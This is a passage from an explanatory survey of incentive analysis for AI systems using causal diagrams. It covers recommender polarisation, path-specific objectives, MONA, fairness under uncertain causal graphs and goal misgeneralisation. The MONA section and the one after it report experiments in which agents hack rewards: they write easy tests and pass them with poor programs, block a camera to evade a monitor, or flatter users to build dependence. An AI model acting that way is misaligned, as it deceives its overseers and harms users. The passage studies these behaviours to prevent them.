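- the developers want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

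The delicate part is manipulable if deliberate influence can easily harm it. Removing the incentive for such influence makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare something both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. In the recommender example, opinions are unstable if the click probability is 0.45, because a system that ignores its effect on opinions still polarises every user.

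### Path-specific objectives

The method trains the system on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate variables. Let $a$ be the action under evaluation, $\bar{a}$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy that the system is assumed to follow later, and $\mathbf{Z}$ the delicate variables. The path-specific objective is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\,a}(\varepsilon).$$

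This is the utility from taking action $a$ if the delicate variables had the values they would have under the default action and everything else responded to $a$ as usual. In the model that defines this objective, no path leads from the action to $\mathbf{Z}$, so an optimal system has no instrumental control incentive on $\mathbf{Z}$.

For the recommender with its original numbers, $\mathbf{Z}$ is the user's opinion. If the default is an apolitical post, the opinion is unpolarised in the calculation, and the political post scores 0.3 and the apolitical one 0.4. If the default is a political post, the opinion is polarised in the calculation, and the political post scores 0.6 and the apolitical one 0.2. The recommender then shows the political post and polarises people, despite having no incentive to polarise them. The developers therefore need a default they trust.

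They also have to estimate what the delicate variables would have been. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt offer three ways:

- simulate how the variables would develop under a trusted policy (a policy baseline);
- use a rule for how they usually develop (a state baseline);
- hold them at their present values (a fixed state).

The estimate must not depend on the system's own action, because that would bring the incentive back. Rewarding clicks predicted from a frozen model of the user's preferences is an example of the fixed-state method. Several earlier remedies for reward tampering are special cases of the path-specific objective.

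### The ice cream and the river

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable. An ordinary agent barges the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by barging and takes the long path.

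If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this by making the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. They also calculated a corrected score, which deducts 11 for barging and which the agent never sees:

| Agent | Average reward | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
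| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Developers could penalise barging here, because everyone agrees that it is bad. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty. But an agent made indifferent by this objective would also have no reason to pull the person out of the river, even if it could.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method in a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network picks an article for each. A click gives a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in the types of article they see.

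The networks learn to predict clicks over 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, the best networks in the population replace the worst. This selection creates the unwanted incentive, because a network that has made its users more predictable gets more clicks later. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They then changed the score used for selection, replacing the users' actual preferences with one of three estimates:

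- the preferences at the start;
- the preferences that random recommendations would have produced;
- preferences in which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular at every step.

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. None reduced accuracy much or much changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

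The drift still continued, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changes them faster, since it keeps showing people the same topics. An earlier remedy, context swapping, moves each network to a different group of users at every step. It slowed learning and drift at first, but eventually made the networks more accurate, which led to more drift.

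### What the method requires

The most serious limit is that, except for effects within a single time step, no experiment can determine these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Suppose today's post affects a user's loyalty, and loyalty affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. To calculate the objective, the developers need to know what the user would click tomorrow given their loyalty after the actual post, and what opinions the same user would hold tomorrow given their loyalty after the default post. They can't observe both, because each user gets only one of the two posts. In a simulator, the developers can run both cases and combine the results, but those results are only as accurate as the simulator.

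Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list other difficulties. Developers need a causal diagram and a way to divide the world into variables. They have to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard for beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice. One bad outcome can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability seems much harder. The paper also imagines a user who happens to find radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender could radicalise that user simply by predicting their interests well.

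Path-specific objectives raise a different problem when the protected variable is a person's judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that honest advice works through beliefs just as manipulation does, so an objective that excludes effects through beliefs would remove the incentive for both. Under such an objective, a mathematics tutor rewarded only when its students do well in tests would no longer have any reason to teach them.

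### Shortening the system's horizon

A newer approach changes how far ahead the system optimises, so that developers don't have to identify each delicate variable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In the multi-step kind, a system earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

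Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits an early action with the rewards that follow later. MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", credits each action only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

$$\max_a \; r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $s_i$ is the current situation. The approval score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

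Farquhar and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to compare the incentives of an ordinary agent and a MONA agent. The ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while the MONA agent has one only on the immediate state, its immediate reward and the approval score. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a later hack, but it still has reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

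They tested the method in three settings, giving both kinds of agent the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, then wrote poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on independent ones.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, changing an applicant's nationality still affected the decisions. After MONA training, it did not.
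- An agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also replaced the overseer's forecast with an outcome by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task and using its result as the approval score. The hacking returned because the model being trained learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to consider nationality. Approval has to depend on whether an action looks sensible in advance, not on what it achieves.

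MONA can't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write a program that just lists the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate. They may also lose good strategies that are hard to understand, such as the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert Go players at first. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for existing systems because they thought the risks were still limited.

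### Work from 2026

The approval scores in the main experiments came from reliable forecasts, which real overseers may not be able to provide. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trained simple classifiers to supply approval in the camera task. The figures for the other two methods come from data that the MONA team had released:

| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
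|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent mostly failed to push even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to hack by pushing in a second. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring back the hacking.

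A short horizon may also fail to prevent manipulation when the system loses nothing by manipulating people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that chooses between the most helpful answer and a flattering one that makes the user more dependent. The flattering answer earns slightly less approval now, but a dependent user gives more approval later. The adviser builds influence up to a level that depends on the weight it gives to future approval. In the paper's example, that level is 1/3 if each round counts for 0.6 times as much as the one before, 8/9 if the factor is 0.9, and about 0.99 if the factor is 0.99.

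If flattery doesn't reduce approval now, the adviser may flatter however short its planning horizon is. It has no reason to build influence at any horizon short of the limit if dependence brings no extra approval. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* therefore gives developers a reason to examine what the system is rewarded for before they examine how far ahead it plans.

Adding terms to the reward can itself create problems. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies language models trained on several reward signals at once and examines whether the rule that combines the signals drives a model towards unwanted behaviour. An evaluator should therefore draw each signal as a separate node when rerunning the tests, including any that the developers added as a repair.

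### Penalising the influence itself

All these changes to the objective leave side effects in place. An impact penalty instead deducts reward for changing a variable, whatever the reason for the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt contrast their approach with such methods, since a system with a path-specific objective doesn't try to leave the delicate variables unchanged. With the distance measure $\delta$ from the definition of an impact incentive, a simple penalised objective is

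$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{U} - \lambda\,\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the baseline policy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the baseline is to show apolitical posts, and the distance is 1 if the user becomes polarised. A recommender trained on actual clicks gets $0.6 - \lambda$ for a political post and 0.4 for an apolitical one, so a penalty above 0.2 stops it from polarising users. For the redesigned recommender that gets 0.45 for political posts before the penalty, a penalty above 0.05 is enough. Developers can therefore remove the incentive first, then use a smaller penalty to deal with the side effect.

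The penalty restores a path from posts through opinions to the objective, so the evaluator will again find an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The direction of that incentive depends on the baseline. If the developers measure distance from the user's opinions at the start, the recommender has an incentive to stop the user from changing their mind at all, perhaps by hiding news that would persuade them. Measuring distance from the opinions the user would have developed under the baseline policy avoids this, but requires the same kind of forecast as a path-specific objective.

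Developers also have to choose $\delta$ and $\lambda$. For the person on the path to the ice cream, any penalty above 9 for barging would be enough. For political opinions, they would have to decide how far apart two sets of views are and how many clicks should offset a given change, but opinions were a delicate variable precisely because such judgements are difficult.

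## When the causal structure is uncertain

Developers can only break causal paths that appear in the diagram. If the diagram is wrong, a redesign may leave the real path open, and an evaluator who reruns the tests will still approve it, because the proofs behind the tests assume the arrows are correct. The evaluator therefore needs to know which mistakes in the diagram are dangerous and how to handle uncertain arrows.

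### How each error changes the verdict

An analysis can miss an incentive if the causal diagram leaves out an arrow. Carey and colleagues imagine a model that predicts drivers' accident risk from their home address and marital status. Race affects where people live. Address doesn't affect how many accidents a driver has, but it does affect how many are recorded, and the model's accuracy depends on the records. An analyst who thought only about driving would leave out the arrow from address to recorded accidents. Address would then look useless for prediction, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model has no incentive to respond to race.

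An extra arrow can cause a false alarm. If an analyst drew an arrow from gender to education in the grade predictor's diagram, gender would become a requisite observation, and the diagram would admit a response incentive on it. False alarms are less dangerous than missed incentives, but they can still do harm, since developers may respond by deleting a useful input.

Leaving out a common cause, such as family income in the earlier admissions example, can hide a response incentive because information travels through the common cause to the system's inputs. A mistake about what the system observes can cause either a false positive or a false negative in the test for response incentives. Neither error affects the tests for instrumental control incentives and impact incentives, because those tests only follow arrows forwards from the decision, and neither error changes those paths.

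| Error in the diagram | Test for response incentives | Tests for instrumental control and impact |
|---|---|---|
| an arrow between other variables is missing | may miss an incentive | may miss an incentive |
| an arrow between other variables is surplus | may give a false alarm | may give a false alarm |
| an arrow points the wrong way | either | either |
| a common cause is missing | may miss an incentive | no effect |
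| the list of inputs is wrong | either | no effect |

A diagram that is right when the analyst draws it can also become wrong later. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams cannot easily express relationships that change over time. If tutors see the predicted grades only in the exam term, a diagram of any other term would have no path from predictions to grades. The analyst could add the term as a variable that switches the effect on and off, or draw every arrow that exists at some point in the year.

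Some changes are harder to anticipate because people react to the system. If applicants learn that the predictor favours certain schools, some may transfer to those schools. The choice of school then depends partly on the predictor's policy, which was not true of the students in the university's records.

### Drawing every doubtful arrow

An evaluator who is unsure about ten arrows has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible diagrams to consider. To rule out an unwanted incentive, it is enough to test one of them, the diagram that includes all ten arrows. This conservative rule follows from the definitions that Everitt and colleagues use:

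1. An arrow means that one variable *may* affect another. A function can ignore any of its inputs, so every model that fits a diagram also fits the same diagram with extra arrows.
2. If none of the extra arrows points into the decision, the system observes the same things as before. It has the same policies to choose from, and the same ones are optimal.
3. A model that has an incentive in the smaller diagram therefore still has it in the larger one, so extra arrows can add admitted incentives but never remove one.
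4. If the diagram with every doubtful arrow rules out an incentive, every diagram with only some of those arrows rules it out too.

The graphical criteria give the same result. Extra arrows leave every existing path in place, and they can't block an open path because the set of known variables is unchanged and a collider can only gain descendants. However, if a new arrow puts a variable downstream of the decision, the value of information test no longer applies to that variable.

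The rule also covers a common cause that may or may not exist. The evaluator adds it as an unobserved variable with arrows to both variables it might affect.

Suppose the evaluator of the redesigned recommender doesn't know whether the developers will refit the click model to new clicks. If the evaluator draws an arrow from new clicks to the model, the diagram again has a path from posts through influenced opinions to predicted clicks, and the design fails. If the design passes without that arrow, its safety depends on the developers not refitting the model, and the evaluator can ask them for evidence that they won't.

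An evaluator can be too cautious. If they rule out no causal links, race might affect every input, and every input might help to predict grades. The only grade predictor sure to pass would then be one with no inputs.

### Where the rule stops

The evaluator can't include both versions of an arrow whose direction is in doubt, because two opposite arrows form a loop. Suppose a recommender earns revenue from the time users spend on a site. Its posts affect both their mood and their time on the site, but the evaluator doesn't know which of these affects the other:

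mood → time on site → revenue

mood ← time on site → revenue

In the upper diagram, the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on mood, while in the lower one, mood is a side effect. The evaluator has to test both diagrams and can rule out the incentive only if neither admits it. Each additional arrow whose direction is uncertain can double the number of diagrams to test, although some combinations are invalid because they contain loops.

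Sometimes the evaluator can avoid a loop by drawing a variable twice, once at an earlier time and once at a later time, as Everitt and colleagues do with the user's opinions. For example, mood in the morning can affect time on the site at noon, which can affect mood in the evening. The diagram can then include both arrows without a loop, and the conservative rule applies again.

An evaluator who isn't sure whether the system receives an input should also run the test for response incentives with and without it, because an extra input can remove an incentive as well as add one. In the earlier example of the biased admissions test, a direct measure of knowledge made the test score useless to the predictor and so removed the predictor's incentive to respond to race.

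The rule does not help when the evaluator wants an incentive to be present. Suppose the evaluator is unsure whether the final reward penalizes the chatbot for ignoring a request to stop. If the evaluator draws the doubtful arrow from the request to the points, the diagram admits a response incentive, and a chatbot with no reason to stop could pass. The evaluator should therefore leave doubtful arrows out. If the incentive disappears without the arrow, the chatbot's compliance depends on the unconfirmed penalty. If the diagram still admits the incentive, the evaluator has to check the numbers to see whether it is actually present.

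### A postcode that carries race

The conservative rule protects only against errors that somebody suspects. In the earlier example of a postcode that matches race 90 per cent of the time, suppose the evaluator assumes that the postcode has nothing to do with race or grades. With high school no longer an input, the diagram is then:

postcode → predicted grade

race → high school → education → grade

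In this diagram the postcode is nonrequisite and no path leads from race to the predicted grade, so the evaluator clears the predictor.

In fact, race affects where applicants live, and the evaluator has missed a single arrow:

predicted grade ← postcode ← race → high school → education → grade

Call the two postcodes 0 and 1, after the race that each usually matches. Since 64 per cent of applicants of race 1 and 46 per cent of those of race 0 earn a good grade, the chances for the two postcodes are

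$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{postcode } 1) = 0.9 \times 0.64 + 0.1 \times 0.46 = 0.622,$$

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{postcode } 0) = 0.9 \times 0.46 + 0.1 \times 0.64 = 0.478.$$

The optimal predictor says "good" for postcode 1 and "poor" for postcode 0. Its accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.622 + 0.5 \times 0.522 = 0.572.$$

The response incentive on race therefore returns. Accuracy rises by only 0.022 from 0.55, but the system predicts "good" for 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. That gap is wider than the gap of 80 per cent against 20 that the university set out to remove.

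If the evaluator had treated the arrow from race to postcode as doubtful, the conservative rule would have revealed the problem. Comparing race and postcode in the application records would also have revealed it, but only if the university collects data on race.

### What data can settle

Records of race and postcode show that the two are related, but not which affects the other. More generally, an analyst can't use records alone to distinguish between diagrams that imply the same d-separations. For example, a chain from high school through education to grade, the same chain reversed, and a fork with education as the common cause all fit the same records. A collider, high school → education ← grade, can be distinguished from these three because knowing the education opens the path instead of blocking it. With enough records, an analyst can therefore recognise colliders and work out the direction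 of some arrows, but more records won't settle the rest.

A little outside knowledge can settle the direction of several arrows. Suppose the records rule out a collider at education, and we know that schools affect education and not the reverse. The arrow between education and grade must then point to grade, because the opposite direction would make education a collider.

Software that infers causal arrows from records usually assumes that two variables are unrelated only when the diagram requires it. The assumption fails if two effects cancel exactly. For example, a high school might raise grades through better teaching and lower them by the same amount through longer journeys, making high school and grade look unrelated.

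Experiments can settle more of the causal structure than records can. Suppose users who see political posts are more polarised than others. The posts may polarise them, or the recommender may choose political posts for people who are already polarised. If the site assigns posts at random, users' original opinions no longer affect which posts they see, so any remaining difference must come from the posts. But a university can't assign race at random, so an evaluator has to rely on records and outside knowledge for the arrows out of race in a causal diagram.

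Even a perfect experiment would leave some counterfactual questions open, as with the lawns in the two towns. In the postcode example, a change of race would change the prediction for between 80 and 100 per cent of applicants. No data can narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same person with two races. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) write in *When Worlds Collide* that the assumptions needed to answer such questions are partly untestable. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) add in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that even data from interventions on every variable would not, in general, be enough to refute a claim about the functions in a model.

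The uncertainty doesn't affect whether the response incentive exists, only how many applicants the predictor treats differently.

### Why incentives need causal assumptions

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) studies how people respond to automated decisions and proves a theorem connecting the limits of records to incentives. For example, a software company filters job applicants partly by how much they have contributed to open-source projects, and some applicants start to contribute more. The filter gives applicants an incentive to improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but it encourages them to game the filter if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. The company's records of skill and contributions could fit either explanation.

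Suppose somebody had a procedure for designing good incentives. It would take records and the cost of changing each feature, then either find a decision rule that improves a chosen outcome or correctly report that none exists. Miller and colleagues show that this procedure could also find the direction of the arrow between any two directly connected variables, $A$ and $B$:

1. Choose $B$ as the outcome to improve.
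2. Set the costs so that people can change $A$ for free but would lose out by changing anything else.
3. If the procedure finds a rule that works, changing $A$ must affect $B$, so the arrow runs from $A$ to $B$.
4. If it reports that no rule exists, the arrow runs from $B$ to $A$.

Repeating this for every connected pair would reveal the direction of every arrow. Records alone can't generally do that, so they can't generally show which decision rules create good incentives either. The proof assumes that wherever $A$ affects $B$, some change in $A$ would raise $B$ on average. This holds for a large class of models but not for all. For example, if $B$ is $A$ multiplied by an independent random number that averages zero, no change in $A$ raises the average of $B$.

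Analysts can't reliably tell whether a decision rule will lead people to improve just by looking at which features it uses. Miller and colleagues describe a rule that rewards only a feature with no effect on the outcome, yet still leads people to improve. This can happen if raising that feature is easier when people also raise another feature that does affect the outcome. An analyst therefore needs to know how hard it is for people to change the features, separately and together, as well as the causal diagram.

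The theorem concerns the incentives that a decision rule gives to people, not those that an objective gives to an AI system, so Carey and colleagues go beyond it when they cite this work about incentives in general. The earlier pair of models in which $W$ copies $D$ is more direct evidence for AI systems, because the two models fit the same records but have different control incentives. Miller and colleagues also caution that their theorem doesn't make incentive design hopeless, because the only obstacle is the usual difficulty of causal inference, which experiments can often overcome.

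### Arrows that follow from the design

Everitt and colleagues reply that design choices determine many of the arrows. This is a good answer for the arrows into the decision and the reward, but not for those between variables in the outside world. The developers of the grade predictor can check whether it receives a postcode, but they can't learn from their code who lives where.

Design documents can also be wrong about the system itself. In 2026, for instance, developers disclosed that supposedly isolated evaluations of AI systems had real internet access. An influence diagram based on the intended design would have lacked an arrow from the systems' actions to outside computers. An evaluator can often check for such an arrow directly, in this case by trying to reach an outside address from within the evaluation.

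### Fairness under several models at once

When experts disagree about the causal model, requiring exact counterfactual fairness under every expert's model is usually too strict, as Russell and colleagues explain. Suppose a law school predicts grades from whole-number test scores. One expert believes that each Black applicant would have scored 5 points higher if they had been white, and another believes 6. Satisfying both means that a Black applicant with a score of 150 must get the same prediction as white applicants with 155 and 156. The same reasoning applies to every other score, so everyone gets the same prediction.

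Russell and colleagues therefore allow small differences. A predictor satisfies their approximate version if changing the sensitive attribute moves a person's prediction by at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They train it to minimise

$$\text{average prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{j} \text{average unfairness under model } j,$$

where, if a model fixes the counterfactual exactly, the unfairness for one person is

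$$\max\{0,\; |\text{prediction} - \text{counterfactual prediction}| - \epsilon\}.$$

A difference smaller than $\epsilon$ costs nothing. The developers choose the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the fairness condition, since larger values reduce accuracy.

Russell and colleagues tested this on two sets of American records, with two causal models for each. The first set covers more than 20,000 law students, and the task is to predict their first-year grades from their earlier grades, test scores and race. One model gives each variable its own source of random variation, while the other adds a hidden variable for knowledge. The second set is the COMPAS records, and its two models differ in which variables directly affect the COMPAS score.

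On the law school data, prediction errors grew as the fairness limit became stricter. On the COMPAS data, even with a low $\delta$, both a simple classifier and a neural network were much more accurate than a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier as $\epsilon$ increased. Russell and colleagues required the fairness limit to hold for only 95 per cent of individuals.

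They considered averaging over the models, weighted by how likely each one is, but rejected this because the averaged prediction could be unfair under one or even all of the models. A regulator might also want a limit on the worst case. Their own method still requires somebody to write down every candidate model, including the form of its functions. If the true model isn't on the list, as with the evaluator who never suspected the postcode, the guarantee doesn't apply.

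### How much hidden confounding it takes

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. It goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer, which addressed the worry that some unmeasured factor caused both. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies it to predictors that are fair only if the diagram has no hidden common causes.

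Their models treat each variable as a function of its direct causes plus an error term. For a law student, the error term for the test score is the part that race and earlier grades don't explain. A predictor that uses only the error terms is counterfactually fair if the model is right. A hidden common cause of grades and test scores would make their error terms correlated, so Kilbertus and colleagues use the size of that correlation, $p$, to measure the confounding. The analysis has four steps:

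1. Fit a model with no correlation and train a fair predictor on its error terms.
2. Fit a second model with a chosen correlation $p$, and treat it as the truth.
3. Use the second model to work out what each person's grades and scores would have been if their race had been different.
4. Give these counterfactual records to the predictor and calculate the average squared change in its predictions.

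With two confounded variables, the analyst can repeat this for a range of correlations. With more than two, the worst case may combine large and small correlations, so Kilbertus and colleagues search for it with an optimisation algorithm. An analyst can also choose an unacceptable level of unfairness, find the smallest correlation that produces it, and ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

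On the law school data, unfairness jumped once the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, then climbed again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The pattern was similar in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, used to predict health from race and three measures of satisfaction at work. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the jump in the law school results came from a slight misfit of the model and the final climb from a numerical problem, so the curve is only a rough guide.

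At every level of confounding tested, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than a predictor that used every variable or one that used everything except race. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fair predictor's score measures how much its predictions change when race changes, while the other two predictors' scores measure how far their predictions on the real records are from the fair predictor's.

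The same way of thinking works for the postcode. If it matches race with probability $m$, the chance of a good grade in postcode 0 is

$$0.46m + 0.64(1 - m) = 0.64 - 0.18m.$$

The predictor switches to "poor" for that postcode when this falls below 0.5, which happens once $m$ exceeds about 0.78. The university therefore only has to establish that the match is well below 78 per cent, not that race and postcode are unrelated. At a match of 80 per cent, just above the threshold, the switch raises accuracy only from 0.55 to 0.554, but the predictor outputs "good" for 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. If a city gradually became more segregated, the match could cross the threshold without any change in the diagram.

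### Partly known graphs

Zuo and colleagues start from what records can show. Their method takes a diagram in which some lines have arrowheads and others don't, because the records fit either direction. Background knowledge can then fill in some of the missing arrowheads. The remaining lines stand for a whole set of possible diagrams, and the method sorts every variable by how it relates to the sensitive attribute across that set:

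- a *definite descendant* is affected by the attribute, directly or through other variables, in every possible diagram;
- a *definite non-descendant* is affected in none of them;
- a *possible descendant* is affected in some but not others.

A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever diagram is correct. This may leave very few inputs, so Zuo and colleagues also tried a relaxed version that includes possible descendants. They compared both with ordinary predictors on simulated data and on the mathematics grades of 395 secondary school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness here is the average change in a person's prediction when the attribute changes, and error is the root mean squared error:

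| Inputs to the predictor | Simulation: unfairness | Simulation: error | Students: unfairness | Students: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 3.490 |
| everything except the sensitive attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.250 | 3.482 |
| definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0 | 3.509 |
| definite non-descendants only | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 3.509 |

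The simulation figures are averages over 100 random diagrams with 10 variables each. A fair predictor that knew the true diagram had an error of 1.065, so most of the loss in accuracy came from the fairness requirement rather than from not knowing every arrow. But in these simulations Zuo and colleagues derived the partly known diagram from the true one instead of learning it from data, which removes one source of mistakes. The zeros for the students are less informative because the researchers generated the counterfactual records from a causal model they had fitted themselves.

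The two fair predictors have the same results for the students because no variable is a possible descendant of the sensitive attribute. Zuo and colleagues prove that this always happens if nothing in the diagram affects the sensitive attribute. Every line that touches the attribute must then point away from it, so developers know which variables it affects even if some arrows elsewhere remain unknown. They can therefore choose fair inputs as well as if they knew the whole diagram. The condition is reasonable for sex, which a student's study time can't change. It fails for religion if birthplace affects religion, unless the developers treat birthplace as a sensitive attribute too.

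An evaluator can use the same sorting to test for response incentives. If all the predictor's inputs are definite non-descendants of race, no possible diagram contains a path from race to the prediction, so the evaluator can rule out the incentive without settling the remaining arrows. With records of race, the method could also have identified the postcode as a descendant. But the method assumes that the records include every common cause and aren't a biased sample. A university that kept records only of admitted students would violate the second assumption, because its past decisions would have determined who was in the data.

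## When the trained system departs from the model

Even if the diagram correctly describes a system's objective and surroundings, training may not produce the optimal system that the tests assume. The check can then raise a false alarm by finding an incentive that the system doesn't act on, or give false assurance when the system does something it had no incentive to do.

| How the system departs from the assumption | Likely error | What would reveal it |
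|---|---|---|
| it is not optimal | false alarm if it misses a profitable strategy, false assurance if it picks up a useless habit | comparing its score with the best attainable, and retraining it on fresh data |
| it learned a goal other than its training objective | either | situations in which the two goals call for different actions |
| it has mistaken beliefs about cause and effect | either | its choices after somebody changes one cause at a time |
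| the incentive is too weak to matter | false alarm | an estimate of what the behaviour is worth |

### Weak incentives and imperfect training

Whether an imperfect system acts on an incentive depends on how much doing so improves its performance. In the earlier illustration, a grade predictor given only an applicant's postcode can reach an accuracy of 0.55 by predicting "good" for everyone. Any predictor that does better must use the postcode and therefore respond to race. If the postcode matches race 90 per cent of the time, the best possible accuracy is 0.572, so a predictor within 0.01 of the best must respond to race. If it matches 80 per cent of the time, the best is 0.554, so a predictor within 0.01 of the best can ignore the postcode.

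The amount of training data matters for a similar reason. Suppose the predictor learns whichever grade was more common among 1,000 past applicants from postcode 0 (again, the figures are illustrative):

| Match between postcode and race | Best prediction for postcode 0 | Training runs that learn "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | poor | about 90% |
| 80% | poor | about 60% |
| 70% | good | about 20% |

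With an 80 per cent match, there is an incentive to respond to race, but about four in ten trained predictors would not do so. With a 70 per cent match, there is no incentive, but about one in five would still respond to race because of chance patterns in the training data. Developers can detect these chance responses by retraining on fresh samples, since a chance pattern will usually disappear, while a strong incentive will keep producing the same behaviour.

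A warning that was a false alarm can also become correct later. With 100,000 applicants from postcode 0 instead of 1,000, nearly every training run would pick up the small advantage of an 80 per cent match.

Even perfect training can leave open which of several optimal policies a system learns. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender that can get every user to watch either by matching their tastes or by showing them addictive content, so both policies are optimal. If the diagram also includes a variable for the user's craving, that variable has no instrumental control incentive, because such an incentive must be present under every optimal policy and craving makes no difference to the recommender's utility under the taste-matching one. A developer who calculated the incentive from the numbers would therefore find none, and could still end up with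 the addictive recommender. A developer who checked only the diagram would have flagged craving, because a path runs from the content through craving to watching.

### Goals that differ from the training objective

A system can score perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid obstacles and collect a coin. By default, the character starts at the left of each level and the coin is at the far right. In experiments by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, which Ward and colleagues discuss, an agent trained on these levels learned to run to the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still avoid obstacles, but it ran on without collecting the coin. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did learn to collect them.

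An influence diagram of the training would correctly show a path from the agent's moves through the coin to the reward. But the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for both goals, so the reward doesn't determine which one it learns. Once the coin moves, a prediction based on the training objective is wrong about what the agent will seek and ignore.

For a safety check, false assurance is the greater danger. In the earlier example, developers redesigned a recommender to earn reward from predicted clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing opinions. If predicted and actual clicks nearly always rise and fall together in training, the recommender might learn to pursue actual clicks. It would then regain the incentive to polarise users that the redesign was meant to remove, and the new diagram would not show it. To detect this, testers would need cases where predicted and actual clicks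 diverge, such as posts that get many clicks only after they have changed the user's mind.

### Mistaken beliefs

A system may also pursue the right goal with a wrong estimate of its actions' effects. Suppose political posts don't change anyone's opinion, and a site has so far shown them only to users who were already polarised, 60 per cent of whom clicked. Unpolarised users would click on a political post 30 per cent of the time and on an apolitical one 40 per cent of the time. A recommender trained on these records, without access to users' opinions, could estimate that any user would click on a political post 60 per cent of the time. It would then show political posts to unpolarised users and lose clicks. An evaluator who worked out the best policy from the true figures would not expect this.

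The opposite error produces a false alarm. If political posts really do polarise people but the recommender has never shown one, it can't have learned that polarising users would increase its reward. An evaluator could detect both errors by assigning posts at random and comparing their actual effects with those implied by the system's choices. But if the developers also trained the recommender on the results, they could teach it to polarise users.

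### Carey's assessment

At the end of his thesis, Carey asks why so few researchers have applied incentive concepts in practice. His main answer is that evaluators often lack the causal knowledge they need. In 2024, most of the leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models that developers could consult, and data on users could be expensive to obtain.

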